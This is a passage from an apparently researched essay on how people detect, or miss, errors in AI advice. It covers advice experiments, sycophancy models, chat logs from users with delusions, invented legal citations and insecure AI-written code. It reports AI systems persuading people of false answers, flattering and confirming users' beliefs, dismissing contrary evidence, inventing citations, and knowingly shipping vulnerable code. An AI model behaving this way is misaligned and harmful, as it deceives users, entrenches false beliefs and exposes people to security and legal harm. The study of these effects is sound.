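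They argue this part of their case but did not measure it. Their experiments compared complete feedback with none, but most people get something in between, such as a friend's doubt or a result that fits the advice only loosely. The experiments do not show how much of this weaker feedback it would take to change how much people rely on the adviser.

### Studies in which people learned without feedback

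Older experiments with human or simulated human advisers found that people could learn who was reliable without learning the right answers. *Advice Taking in Decision Making* (Yaniv and Kleinberger, 2000) found that advisers quickly acquire a reputation and lose a good one more easily than they gain it. Jones and colleagues describe one task in which people guessed the years of historical events and received an adviser's best guess and a range. Someone who doesn't know when the US Constitution was signed can still tell that an adviser who guesses 1450, or gives a range of nine centuries, doesn't know either. When there are only two options to choose between, neither answer can be absurdly far off. A chatbot can also give a fluent explanation for an implausible answer.

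Pescetelli and Yeung (2018), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, proposed that people use their own confidence as a substitute for feedback. A person who is sure of an answer can infer that an adviser who disagrees is probably wrong, but learns less from a disagreement when only guessing. To test this, they flashed two boxes of dots on a screen for about a sixth of a second and asked 46 participants which held more. Participants answered, heard advice from one of four simulated advisers, and answered again. Two advisers were right 80 per cent of the time and two 60 per cent, and each advised every participant 100 times. Half of the participants heard a tone when their final answer was wrong. Even without the tone, the more accurate advisers had more influence on people's answers. Participants also tended to rate the more accurate advisers as more trustworthy,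 but among the 23 who heard no tone the difference was too small to be sure of.

We can calculate when this method could work. Suppose a person and an adviser answer questions with two options, the person is right with probability *a* and the adviser with probability *b*, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*).

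| How often the person is right | Agreement with an adviser who is right 80% of the time | Agreement with an adviser who is right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 56% | 52% |
| 70% | 62% | 54% |
| 90% | 74% | 58% |

Participants in the dots task were right about 70 per cent of the time before hearing any advice, so the better advisers would have agreed with them noticeably more often than the worse ones. Someone who does no better than chance would agree equally often with good and bad advisers, and so could not tell them apart by counting agreements. Jones and colleagues' students were in that position on their first four questions. They got two right and were just as sure of their two wrong answers, and the adviser agreed with them on two. The researchers acknowledge that this may have prevented the kind of learning that Pescetelli and Yeung found. Both results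 can be right, because people can judge an adviser without feedback only where they already know enough to be right more often than not.

The method also fails when the person and the adviser make the same mistakes. In a second experiment, Pescetelli and Yeung included an adviser who was right only 60 per cent of the time but agreed with the participant 80 per cent of the time, mainly by sharing the participant's errors. Participants who got no feedback said they trusted the advisers who agreed with them, regardless of how accurate those advisers were. A chatbot that has learned a popular misconception will probably seem reliable to users who share it, and one that just agrees with its users could earn their trust without being accurate.

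The students also had far less practice than the people who judged dots, with five short conversations instead of 100 pieces of advice from each adviser. Nobody paid them to be right, and the researchers measured their beliefs immediately afterwards, so the experiments don't show whether those beliefs lasted. The researchers also told GPT-4.5 to persuade the students and win their trust, whereas ordinary assistants are wrong for other reasons. This could bias the results in either direction. A skilled liar may be harder to catch than a system that makes honest errors, but an adviser that is always wrong gives people far more evidence that it is unreliable than one that is occasionally wrong.

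Newer models may give fewer signs that they are wrong. When GPT-4.5 had to defend a false answer, it admitted the truth in 4.6 per cent of conversations. On the same set of questions, GPT-5 never did so in 702 conversations. But everyone who talked to GPT-5 saw the right answers, so the experiments do not show whether adults other than students would do any better with a newer model and no feedback.

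### Slow revision even with the answers

People who get feedback on an AI system learn from it slowly. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reports the full results of the experiment that *The Belief Update Gate* later reanalysed. Participants worked through ten questions on each of three tasks: finding grammatical errors, planning a trip and answering questions about pictures. The researchers scripted the AI's answers so that 30, 60 and 90 per cent were right.

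The researchers compared each change of belief with the change that Bayes' theorem required. That depends on how firmly each person held their starting belief, so they asked in advance what the person would think if the AI's next answer were right, and if it were wrong. Suppose someone begins 70 per cent sure that the AI will be right, and holds that belief as firmly as if they had already seen it get seven answers out of ten right. A wrong answer would make that seven out of eleven, so their estimate should fall to about 64 per cent. On average, participants moved in the right direction but only about half as far as they should have, which in this example would leave the estimate at about 67 per cent.

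Beliefs about the AI's accuracy also carried over from one task to the next. People who rated it 10 percentage points higher at the end of one task rated it about 3 points higher at the start of the next, although the AI's accuracy in grammar did not indicate its accuracy in planning a trip. People also let the AI answer for them more often when they thought it was more accurate.

### Giving up "I don't know"

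People who know that they don't know something may look it up or ask someone else, but AI advice can take away that protection before any feedback arrives. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They could always decline to answer. Some could also consult an AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, and the researchers had chosen questions that it nearly always got wrong.

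In one experiment, people without the AI declined to answer 44 per cent of the time, and people who could consult it declined 3 per cent of the time. When the researchers displayed the advice automatically, as search engines now often do, the share of questions people declined fell from 35 to 1 per cent. Across the conditions that did not pay for accuracy, people without the AI answered correctly 27.5 per cent of the time and people with it 9.2 per cent. People with the AI answered more questions but got fewer right, so some of them must have got questions wrong that they would have got right without it.

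The effect on calibration was even greater. In the experiment that measured confidence, people without the AI rated their confidence at 29.6 out of 100 on average and were right 28 per cent of the time, so their average confidence was close to their accuracy. People with the AI rated their confidence at 75.9 on average and were right 10 per cent of the time.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that participants cannot have been sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, because the advice was nearly always wrong. But participants did not know that the researchers had picked questions to defeat the AI. If they had found chatbots reliable before, it was reasonable to expect good answers to questions about films. The experiments therefore show that people did not detect false answers, not that they were foolish to ask. As the researchers say, nobody has tested whether "I don't know" would disappear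 to the same extent when the AI is usually right. In that case, its disappearance would often do no harm.

Financial incentives helped a little. In some of the experiments, people gained ten cents for each right answer and lost ten for each wrong one. With a reminder before every question, they consulted the AI on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and declined to answer 8 per cent of the time instead of 2 per cent. People who faced the same stakes without the AI declined 41 per cent of the time.

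### How many errors does a user see?

Ordinary users see far fewer errors than the participants in these experiments. Suppose that 1 in 100 of a chatbot's answers is wrong, and that the user discovers 1 in 10 of those errors. In 1,000 answers, or more than three months at ten questions a day, the chatbot will make ten errors on average and the user will discover one. The chatbot will appear to be right 99.9 per cent of the time instead of 99 per cent, and the user may go on believing the other nine errors. If users discover errors at random, about 37 per cent of them will not have discovered any after 1,000 answers.

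| Wrong answers per 1,000 | Share that comes to light | Errors the user sees | Errors the user misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 in 10 | 9 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 in 10 | 1 | 9 |
| 50 | 1 in 10 | 5 | 45 |
| 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 | 99 |

The chatbots in the second and last rows look the same to the user, although one is wrong ten times as often as the other. A chatbot can therefore seem equally good at two subjects when it is much worse at the one where users seldom discover its errors.

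For many subjects, the true error rate is probably higher than 1 in 100. When GPT-5 argued for the right answer in Jones and colleagues' experiment, 4.8 per cent of its conversations contained a false statement, usually one wrong detail in an otherwise correct argument. Nearly half of these were about one question, whether the Earth would be smoother than a billiard ball if it shrank to the same size. The model repeatedly gave the height of Mount Everest on that scale as about 0.15 millimetres, but the correct figure is about 0.04. Because the model's final answer was right, even people who saw the correct answer had no reason to doubt the detail.

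Other reported error rates are much higher. Tangermann, in *Just Giving Up*, cites a BBC study in which leading chatbots gave wrong answers 45 per cent of the time, though that study dates from 2025, was about news, and counted serious faults such as poor sourcing as well as false statements. The rate also varies from question to question. Marcoccia and colleagues tried their film questions on three much stronger models, GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All three were often right about the other films but failed the question about which vehicle a character called Monica drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*.

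The assumption that 1 error in 10 comes to light is harder to check, because nobody can count the errors that users miss. The film experiments are a rough comparison. When wrong advice appeared automatically and nothing was at stake, people gave the right answer 7 per cent of the time, declined to answer 1 per cent of the time, and gave a false answer, perhaps usually the AI's, 92 per cent of the time. People would surely do better in subjects they know well.

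The share of errors that users notice may also fall as the systems improve. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) reports that obvious errors are easy to catch but plausible ones go unnoticed, and warns that people may stop checking once AI is right often enough. Suppose that a chatbot's error rate falls from 2 in 100 to 1 in 100, but the share of errors that users notice falls from 1 in 5 to 1 in 10. In 1,000 answers, a user would notice one error instead of four, so the chatbot would seem four times as reliable as before when it is only twice as reliable. The number of errors the user misses would still fall, from 16 to 9. But a user who responds to the apparent improvement by asking nearly twice as many questions would miss as many errors as before.

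## What happens when the AI's replies are taken as evidence?

People often ask a chatbot to assess an idea of their own. The vitamin user, for example, might mention getting through last winter without a cold and ask whether the tablets are working. The chatbot calls this a promising sign and describes a study in which people who took vitamins had fewer colds. After ten such exchanges, the user has ten new reasons to believe in the tablets and feels that the idea has survived a good deal of questioning. But if the chatbot chose each reply to fit the user's idea, it would have found ten reasons for the opposite idea just as easily, so its replies contain no information about vitamins.

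### Why agreement adds nothing

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) puts this argument into mathematical form. It models a user who follows Bayes' theorem perfectly. The user has some initial evidence, picks a hypothesis that fits it, tells the chatbot the hypothesis and receives a new piece of data. What the user learns depends on how the chatbot chooses the data.

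An honest source ignores the user's hypothesis and draws data from the process the user wants to understand. Over many exchanges, the user's confidence in the true hypothesis approaches 100 per cent, as long as it was among those the user considered. A sycophantic source supplies the data the user would expect to see if their own hypothesis were true. The user treats these data as evidence about the world and becomes more confident in the hypothesis. When Batista and Griffiths averaged over all the hypotheses that users might name and all the data they might then receive, the probability that users gave to each hypothesis was exactly what it had been before the conversation.

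Suppose a thousand people are undecided about whether a herbal tea helps people sleep, which it doesn't. Half happen to tell a sycophantic chatbot that it does, and half that it doesn't. They treat each reply as having a 60 per cent chance of being right, so a reply in favour of the tea raises a person's confidence in it from 50 to 60 per cent, and a reply against lowers it to 40. After one reply, 300 of the 500 who spoke for the tea are at 60 per cent and 200 are at 40. Among the 500 who spoke against it, 200 are at 60 and 300 are at 40. Average confidence across all thousand is still 50 per cent. If everyone keeps telling the chatbot the same thing, the average confidence of the two halves moves steadily apart.

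| | At the start | After a long conversation with an honest source | After a long conversation with a sycophantic source |
|---|---|---|---|
| People almost certain that the tea works | 0 | almost none | about 500 |
| People almost certain that it doesn't | 0 | almost all | about 500 |
| Average probability given to the truth | 50% | nearly 100% | 50% |

A sycophantic source sends believers exactly the mix of reports that an honest one would send if the tea worked, so they can't tell from the replies which kind of source they have. Either way, they would need about 57 reports on average to become 99 per cent sure. This can happen even to people who aren't vain or biased, as long as they assume that the chatbot is reporting on the world.

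### A test with number rules

Batista and Griffiths tested the argument with a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. People see the numbers 2-4-6 and try to work out the rule behind them. In Wason's version, they proposed other triples and learned whether each one fitted. Someone who suspected "even numbers going up by two" would typically try 8-10-12 and hear that it fitted. But the rule was any three increasing numbers, so 8-10-12 fitted both the rule and the mistaken guess.

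In the new version, the rule was that all three numbers are even. The 557 participants could not propose their own triples. In each of three rounds, they guessed the rule, rated from 0 to 100 how likely the guess was to be right, and then received another example from GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model. The examples fitted the true rule, so the chatbot did not need to say anything false. The groups differed in how the chatbot chose the examples.

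| How the chatbot chose its examples | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random, from a list of even triples | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| By default, with no instructions on choosing | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

People who saw random examples were five times as likely to find the rule as those who used the default chatbot. Most of them still failed, but they became much less confident in their guesses, whereas the default group became more confident, though hardly anyone in it found the rule. Flattery did not cause the difference. In a fifth group, whose chatbot was told to praise them and make them feel clever, 11.8 per cent found the rule, more than in the default group.

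Several other comparisons are weaker. Batista and Griffiths predicted that examples chosen to fit people's guesses would lead to fewer discoveries than examples chosen to contradict them, but the gap between 8.4 and 14.1 per cent could be due to chance. The default chatbot did worse than the contradicting one, but the difference was significant only on a lenient, one-sided test. It did not differ significantly from the confirming chatbot in discoveries or confidence, which Batista and Griffiths take as a sign that ordinary chatbots behave like confirming ones. The two groups' discovery rates also passed an equivalence test, but that test allowed a difference of up to 11.9 percentage points, twice the default group's discovery rate.

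More people dropped out of the group given random examples, where 16.1 per cent gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8 per cent in the confirming group. Even if 16 per cent of the random group had also failed to give a final answer, and all of them would have got it wrong, about 25 per cent of the group would still have found the rule. The main result therefore seems to hold for a low-stakes puzzle in which the chatbot is the only source of examples.

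### A rational user and a sycophantic chatbot

In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026), Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues apply similar reasoning to delusional spirals, in which long conversations with a chatbot leave people dangerously sure of outlandish beliefs. One of their cases is Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, who began using a chatbot for office work and within weeks believed that he was living in a false universe. Chandra and colleagues asked whether someone who reasons perfectly could also fall into such a spiral.

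The results come from simulated conversations, with no real people or real chatbot. The user wants to know whether a claim is true, for example that vaccines are safe, and starts out 50 per cent sure. In each round the user first states an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to their current belief, so someone who is 70 per cent sure that vaccines are safe says so 70 per cent of the time. The chatbot privately receives two reports, such as news headlines, each with a 60 per cent chance of pointing to the truth. In an impartial reply, it picks one at random and reports it accurately. In a sycophantic reply, it gives whatever most supports the opinion the user has just stated, inventing a report if necessary. The user then updates their belief by Bayes' theorem, assuming that the chatbot is impartial.

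Chandra and colleagues varied the share of sycophantic replies from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of ten, and ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each step. They counted how often the user became at least 99 per cent sure of the falsehood. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot, but it happened half the time with one that always agreed, because its replies contained no information and the user's first opinions decided the result. Even when only a tenth of replies were sycophantic, it happened more often than with none. Chandra and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate that leading models were sycophantic 50 to 70 per cent of the time. Chatbots that made up reports at random also misled users, but less often than those that made them up to please the user.

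Stopping chatbots from inventing things helped in the simulations, but a chatbot that told only the truth could still mislead people by choosing which truths to tell. In the model, only 40 per cent of reports point to the falsehood that vaccines are dangerous, but when the chatbot has two reports, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one does (1 − 0.6²). A user who says that vaccines are dangerous can therefore get a true report supporting that view 64 per cent of the time. For a user who says that they are safe, the figure is 84 per cent.

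If the chatbot always chooses in this way, its replies move users towards the truth when they give the truth a probability above about 29 per cent, and away from it when they give it less. Most users start high enough to end up right. But if the first three replies are all misleading, the user's probability for the truth falls to 23 per cent, and the chatbot's later choices tend to lower it further. Given enough rounds, about 15 per cent of users would become 99 per cent sure of the falsehood, compared with less than 1 per cent if the chatbot were impartial.

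Another remedy is to warn people. Chandra and colleagues simulated a user who knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic and tries to work out from its replies how often it is. Such users were misled much less often. When most replies were sycophantic, they noticed the constant agreement, stopped believing the chatbot and stayed undecided. But when between 10 and 50 per cent of replies were sycophantic, they still went wrong more often than with an impartial chatbot. Because the replies are sometimes informative, it is reasonable for the user to give them some weight, and occasionally this leads to a false belief. Chandra and colleagues compare the chatbot to a prosecutor who can win more convictions by choosing evidence carefully, even from a judge who knows the prosecutor's strategy.

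Combining the two remedies did not remove the effect either. Warned users did worse with a chatbot that selected true reports than with one that invented false ones, probably because selection is harder to detect.

The remaining risk for an ideal reasoner is small, however. A user who allows correctly for everything the chatbot might be doing is well calibrated, so they can become 99 per cent sure of a falsehood in only about 1 conversation in 100, averaged over the levels of sycophancy they thought possible. Most of the harm in the model therefore comes from wrongly assuming that the chatbot is impartial. Chandra and colleagues point out that even a tiny increase in risk matters when a billion people use chatbots. Real people may also make poor use of a warning. Torres came to suspect that his chatbot was sycophantic but kept spiralling, as did Allan Brooks, who thought he had made a great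 mathematical discovery.

### How much outside evidence would break the loop?

In both models the user learns about the world only through the chatbot. Real users also read the news, talk to friends and see what happens when they act on their beliefs. Chandra and colleagues' model can be extended to estimate how much this outside information would help. The table assumes a user who is almost certain of the falsehood, repeats it in every round and also makes observations outside the conversation. Each observation has the same 60 per cent chance of pointing to the truth as the reports the chatbot receives. The table gives the number of outside observations per reply that would just balance the chatbot's influence.

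| Share of replies that are sycophantic | If the chatbot invents reports | If it only selects true ones |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.5 | none |
| 50% | 2 | 0.2 |
| 70% | 3.2 | 0.7 |
| 100% | 5 | 1.4 |

Someone who asks a chatbot ten questions a day and gets sycophantic replies to half of them would need more than 20 outside observations a day to correct a false belief if the chatbot invents reports, but only a little more than two if it tells the truth selectively. Preventing fabrication therefore greatly reduces the outside feedback needed, even though it doesn't remove the effect of sycophancy. If only 25 per cent of the replies are sycophantic, a truthful chatbot's impartial replies are enough to correct the belief without outside observations.

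These figures assume weak evidence. An observation that is ten times more likely if the belief is false outweighs nearly six agreeing replies, and an error message from Git would outweigh almost any number of them. So the loop is most dangerous on subjects where outside evidence is scarce or weak, such as whether a vitamin prevents colds.

The effect of past agreement is also hard to undo if users counted every reply as separate evidence. After 40 agreeing replies, they would need about seven strong contrary observations to return to their original level of belief. If they realised that the replies had all followed from their own suggestion, they could discard all 40 at once.

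*Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, 2026) presents a theoretical model that includes outside evidence. The feedback in the model depends on how strongly the chatbot echoes the user and how much the user likes flattery. Above a critical feedback strength, beliefs can settle in either of two stable states, one true and one false. At twice that strength, a user with no initial leaning who ends up in the false state is about 90 per cent sure of the false belief. Increasing a steady flow of contrary evidence gradually lowers this figure to about 79 per cent. A slightly stronger flow makes the false state disappear, and the user moves to the true one. If real beliefs behave like this, contrary evidence may seem to have little effect until shortly before it succeeds. But in this model the evidence still reaches the user through the chatbot, and a chatbot that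 picks true sources to suit the user makes the false state harder to leave.

### Conversations with people who had delusions

Sometimes people bring outside evidence into the conversation and the chatbot explains it away. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied 391,562 messages from the chatbot conversations of 19 people who reported psychological harm. One of them offered articles and the accounts of people they knew as evidence against the idea that the AI was conscious. The chatbot dismissed this evidence and convinced the user that they were in danger because they had discovered something others wanted to suppress. Someone who believes this can take further objections as part of the cover-up.

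The researchers used an AI model to sort the messages into 28 categories. More than 70 per cent of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic, for instance praising the user or giving grand significance to the user's ideas. The model also counted 6,145 messages that dismissed contrary evidence, about 3 per cent of all chatbot messages, but that count is unreliable. Human raters checked 20 messages for this behaviour, half of which the model had picked out, and there was no message in which most of them saw it. The researchers used a stricter threshold for the final count, but none of the 20 messages reached it, so the check could not show whether that threshold worked.

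Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used the same group's logs to study how delusional messages from users and chatbots affected later ones. A statistical model in which users and chatbots influenced each other fitted the logs much better than one in which chatbots had no influence on users. The strongest influence over whole conversations was the effect of the chatbot's earlier messages on its own later ones, which on average roughly tripled the odds that its next message would endorse a delusion. The simulated chatbots in Chandra and colleagues' model respond only to the opinion the user has just stated. But a real chatbot may keep supporting an idea after the user begins to doubt it, because the idea is already in the conversation.

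These studies cannot show that chatbots caused the delusions. A person whose mental state is getting worse might produce the same sequence of messages, and an experiment that tried to induce delusions would be unethical. Participants took part because something had gone wrong, so the logs cannot be used to estimate how common such spirals are. Jared Moore, who led the first study, told Dupré (2026), in *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns*, that chatbots "seem to encourage, or at least play a role in" these spirals.

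Most of the messages that the researchers could trace to a model came from GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), raters noted that its successor, GPT-5, consistently challenged users' false claims but often began with a remark that seemed to endorse them. *DelusionEval* (2026), which tests chatbots on conversations from 18 people who reported delusional spirals, found that current systems still behave in ways typical of these spirals.

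In *Hallucinating with AI* (2025), the philosopher Lucy Osler argues that a chatbot's agreement is convincing because people check their sense of reality against other people, and a chatbot can seem like a second witness. Someone who hears a ringing noise may ask whether their partner hears it too, and a "yes" is good evidence because the partner can hear the noise independently. But a chatbot usually has to accept the user's account of what happened. When Osler asked one how to recover an inheritance that her mother was supposedly hiding in a Swiss vault, it took the story as true and suggested lawyers.

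Osler's main case is Jaswant Singh Chail, who went to Windsor Castle in 2021 with a loaded crossbow to kill the Queen. He believed he was an assassin from the *Star Wars* films, and his chatbot companion had told him he was well trained. Osler argues that such a belief is spread across the person and the chatbot because they develop it together. Her account also points to a limit of the formal models, in which an honest chatbot has its own access to the facts. When people talk about their private lives, even a chatbot with no tendency to please may have only what they tell it to go on.

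### How people treat an AI that disagrees

If agreement keeps the loop going, a chatbot that disagreed might break it. In *What's the Difference?*, Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026) gave 81 people descriptions of symptoms and asked them to choose one of three diagnoses. Participants then heard an AI recommendation that either matched or contradicted their choice, and chose again. They changed their diagnosis in 45.7 per cent of cases when the AI contradicted them and in 1.2 per cent when it agreed.

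Participants' confidence rose when the AI agreed with them but hardly changed when it disagreed. The researchers had scripted the AI's recommendations to agree or disagree with whatever each person chose, so its agreement was no evidence that a diagnosis was right. Participants had no way of knowing this, and trusting a real second opinion would have been reasonable. The researchers did not mark any diagnosis as correct, so the experiment can't show whether people who deferred to the AI were better off.

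Evidence on how much a sycophantic chatbot adds to people's confidence is mixed. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), a sycophantic chatbot widened the gap in confidence between people who leaned in opposite directions, as the formal models predict. An ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap, though this effect was not clear in every analysis. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people became more confident on average after talking to an AI, and the increase did not differ significantly between sycophantic and objective versions. Discussing a subject with an AI may make people surer of their opinion even when it doesn't flatter them.

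People may also prefer not to use an AI that disagrees with them. Participants in the same study rated the objective version lower on respect than the others. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), people gave a chatbot that opposed their view a lower average trust rating (4.56) than one that supported it (5.17). But they gave the highest rating (5.49) to a chatbot that presented both sides, so people can trust an AI that doesn't simply agree with them.

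Users can also encounter disagreement by asking several AI systems. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), people became more confident when a panel of AI advisers was unanimous and less confident when it was split, and a single dissenter seemed to be enough to lower their confidence. Asking several systems helps only if they reach their answers independently. A user who presents the same favourite theory to three sycophantic chatbots will probably get three endorsements. Ghosh and colleagues suggest starting several conversations, leaning slightly towards a different answer in each, and seeing whether the chatbot finds evidence for every answer.

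## Where does experience catch AI errors quickly?

False beliefs that people get from an AI system seldom last long in work that can be tested within minutes, outside the conversation and without relying on anyone's opinion. For example, a chatbot can praise a bad program as warmly as a bad theory, but the program will still fail when the user runs it.

Like the made-up Git command, a function that doesn't exist fails as soon as the programmer uses it, so the programmer tests the chatbot's claim without meaning to. The error message normally includes the function's name and the line of code, which leaves little doubt about the cause.

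Proof checkers, programs that verify mathematical proofs written in a formal language, accept a proof only if every step follows from the definitions and earlier results. But they don't check whether the formal statement is the one the mathematician intended. Suppose someone asks an AI system to prove that every whole number above 1 has a prime factor, and the system states the theorem only for even numbers. The checker will accept a correct proof of this weaker claim, and the user will discover the mistake only by reading the statement.

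Directions and recipes give less precise feedback. A driver who follows a chatbot's directions to the station and ends up at a farm knows within minutes that they were wrong. If the directions take a needlessly long route to the station, the driver still arrives and has no reason to suspect an error. A cook whose recipe calls for a tablespoon of salt instead of a teaspoon can taste the mistake that evening. If a cake fails to rise, the cook may blame the oven or old baking powder rather than the recipe. A recipe that slightly undercooks chicken may be used many times before anyone falls ill.

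In all these cases, failure is much better evidence than success. A single wrong result shows that a program has a fault, but a program that mishandles 1 input in 1,000 has a 90 per cent chance of passing 100 random trials. The programmer would need about 3,000 trials for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the fault.

### Court filings with invented citations

Lawyers support their arguments by citing earlier court decisions, which AI systems sometimes invent. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, recalls the best-known example, from 2023, when a judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers for a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up. Anyone can look up a citation, often for free, but a brief containing an invented case looks like any other, so a lawyer can file it without checking. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) point out in *Who Checks the Citations?*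 that the checking then falls to the opposing lawyers, law clerks and judges.

The fullest record of these errors is Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database of court decisions in cases where a party relied on material that AI had invented. Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, put the total at 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026. According to Hicks, most involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers.

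The number of new cases seems to be falling. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. These add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 from earlier years. But Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at only 712 in the last days of 2025, so Charlotin has probably added more than 200 older decisions since then. He may also find more from the recent quarters, which would make the decline smaller.

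Charlotin credits the decline largely to better AI models and tools, but Liu and colleagues found some evidence that improvement has not been steady. They gave the same 92 drafting requests to eight successive ChatGPT models and looked up more than 8,000 citations. About 25 per cent were false in the early GPT-3.5 models and 1.2 per cent in the best version of GPT-4o, from 2024, but the rate rose to 6.6 per cent in GPT-5.1, from late 2025. Newer models have since replaced GPT-5.1, so Charlotin may still be right about 2026.

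AI errors in court filings come to light mainly because the two sides in a lawsuit are opponents. Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, examined 114 American cases up to October 2025 in which the opposing lawyers, the court or both had identified errors in a lawyer's filing. According to a Delaware court order, *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* (Will, 2026), the plaintiffs filed a brief on 22 January 2026, and by 27 January the defendants had pointed out its invented citations and quotations. The plaintiffs' lawyer accused the defendants of seeking a "litigation advantage", a motive that makes the legal system fairly good at catching this kind of error.

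Opposing lawyers can also miss fake citations. The ABA Journal describes a California dispute over shared custody of a dog, in which one lawyer cited two fake cases in a letter. The other lawyer replied without noticing, and the trial court missed them too. Several American courts have recently faulted lawyers for failing to catch fake citations in their opponents' filings.

Nobody knows what share of invented citations gets caught. Charlotin's database includes only those that a court dealt with in a decision, and he notes that the full number must be larger. The count therefore gives selective feedback on legal AI, much as hiring records do on job applicants.

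Other legal errors are harder to see. The table combines Hicks's list with results from Liu and colleagues, who asked AI systems to find errors planted in old appeal briefs, along with real AI mistakes about what cases had decided. GPT-5, using legal databases, found the largest share.

| Mistake | What exposes it | Share GPT-5 found |
|---|---|---|
| The case doesn't exist | Looking up the citation | More than 80% |
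| The quotation is slightly wrong | Comparing it with the decision | 95% |
| The page reference is wrong | Turning to the page | 53% |
| The case doesn't support the point | Reading the case carefully | 83% |
| A later court has set the case aside | A service that tracks later rulings | Not tested |
| The argument harms the client | A lawyer who knows the client and the case | Not tested |

These figures overstate how well automatic checking worked, because about six in ten of the passages that GPT-5 flagged were sound. Page references were hard to check partly because many free copies of decisions lack the official page numbers. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) quotes a federal appeals court, which said in February 2026 that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or false statements of law. If these are replacing invented cases, the remaining errors will take longer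 to find.

### What running the code doesn't test

Programming also includes claims that get quick feedback and claims that get almost none.

| What the programmer believes | What would show that it is false | When this usually happens |
|---|---|---|
| The program runs | Running it | Within seconds |
| It gives the right answer in ordinary cases | Comparing its output with a known answer | Within minutes, if anyone compares |
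| It copes with unusual inputs | An unusual input | After days or years |
| Other people can extend it easily | Someone trying to extend it | After months or years |
| It is secure | An attack or an expert inspection | Perhaps never |

Security is the hardest to judge from experience because an insecure program usually works normally. Suppose an AI system writes a login page that puts whatever a visitor types straight into a database command. The page works when the programmer tests it with an ordinary name and password, and it may go on to work for thousands of honest customers. But an attacker who types a fragment of database code instead of a name may be able to log in as someone else or copy all the records. Even a theft of data may leave no visible trace.

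*Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) reports an early experiment in which people did security-related programming tasks. Those with an AI assistant wrote significantly less secure code than those without, and were more likely to believe their code was secure. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024) discusses this result alongside an experiment by Sandoval and colleagues, in which people writing C with AI suggestions produced only 10 per cent more security bugs than a control group. Both experiments used assistants far weaker than today's.

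Better assistants have not removed the problem. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) tested AI agents, systems that write and run code with little supervision, on realistic tasks. More than 70 per cent of the code that worked correctly had exploitable vulnerabilities. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) examined public applications whose makers had described what they wanted and left the coding to AI. It found at least one vulnerability in 91 per cent of them, and rated about two thirds of the 1,186 vulnerabilities critical or high in severity. The agents often recognised a security risk and delivered the insecure code anyway, so a finished program is poor evidence that the agent saw nothing wrong with it.

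Programs that people write by hand have vulnerabilities too, so the 91 per cent doesn't show how much AI adds. These figures also don't measure what programmers believe. Programmers who have read about insecure AI code may now be warier than Perry and colleagues' participants were, although seeing their own programs work would give them little reason to be.

### After the change goes in

Companies keep records of what happens to code after programmers finish it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had asked them to double their output with AI, and 196,212 of their pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues can review before merging. By April 2026 each active developer was submitting about twice as many pull requests as in early 2025, and the company labelled some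 90 per cent of them as AI-written.

Reverts, which are changes that cancel an earlier one, grew more slowly than changes overall, so their share of the total fell slightly. If much of the AI's work had been bad in ways that people noticed, developers would have had to undo more of it. He and colleagues read the slower growth in reverts as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

But developers revert a change only after someone has found something wrong with it, and over the same period the share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent. The share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. Automated AI review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent and may have caught faults that people used to catch. The steady revert rate could therefore mean that the AI's changes were about as good as the earlier ones or that more faults went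 unnoticed. Bug fixes per developer also grew faster than changes in general (2.6 times against 1.8), but the researchers couldn't tell whether these fixes repaired old faults or new ones.

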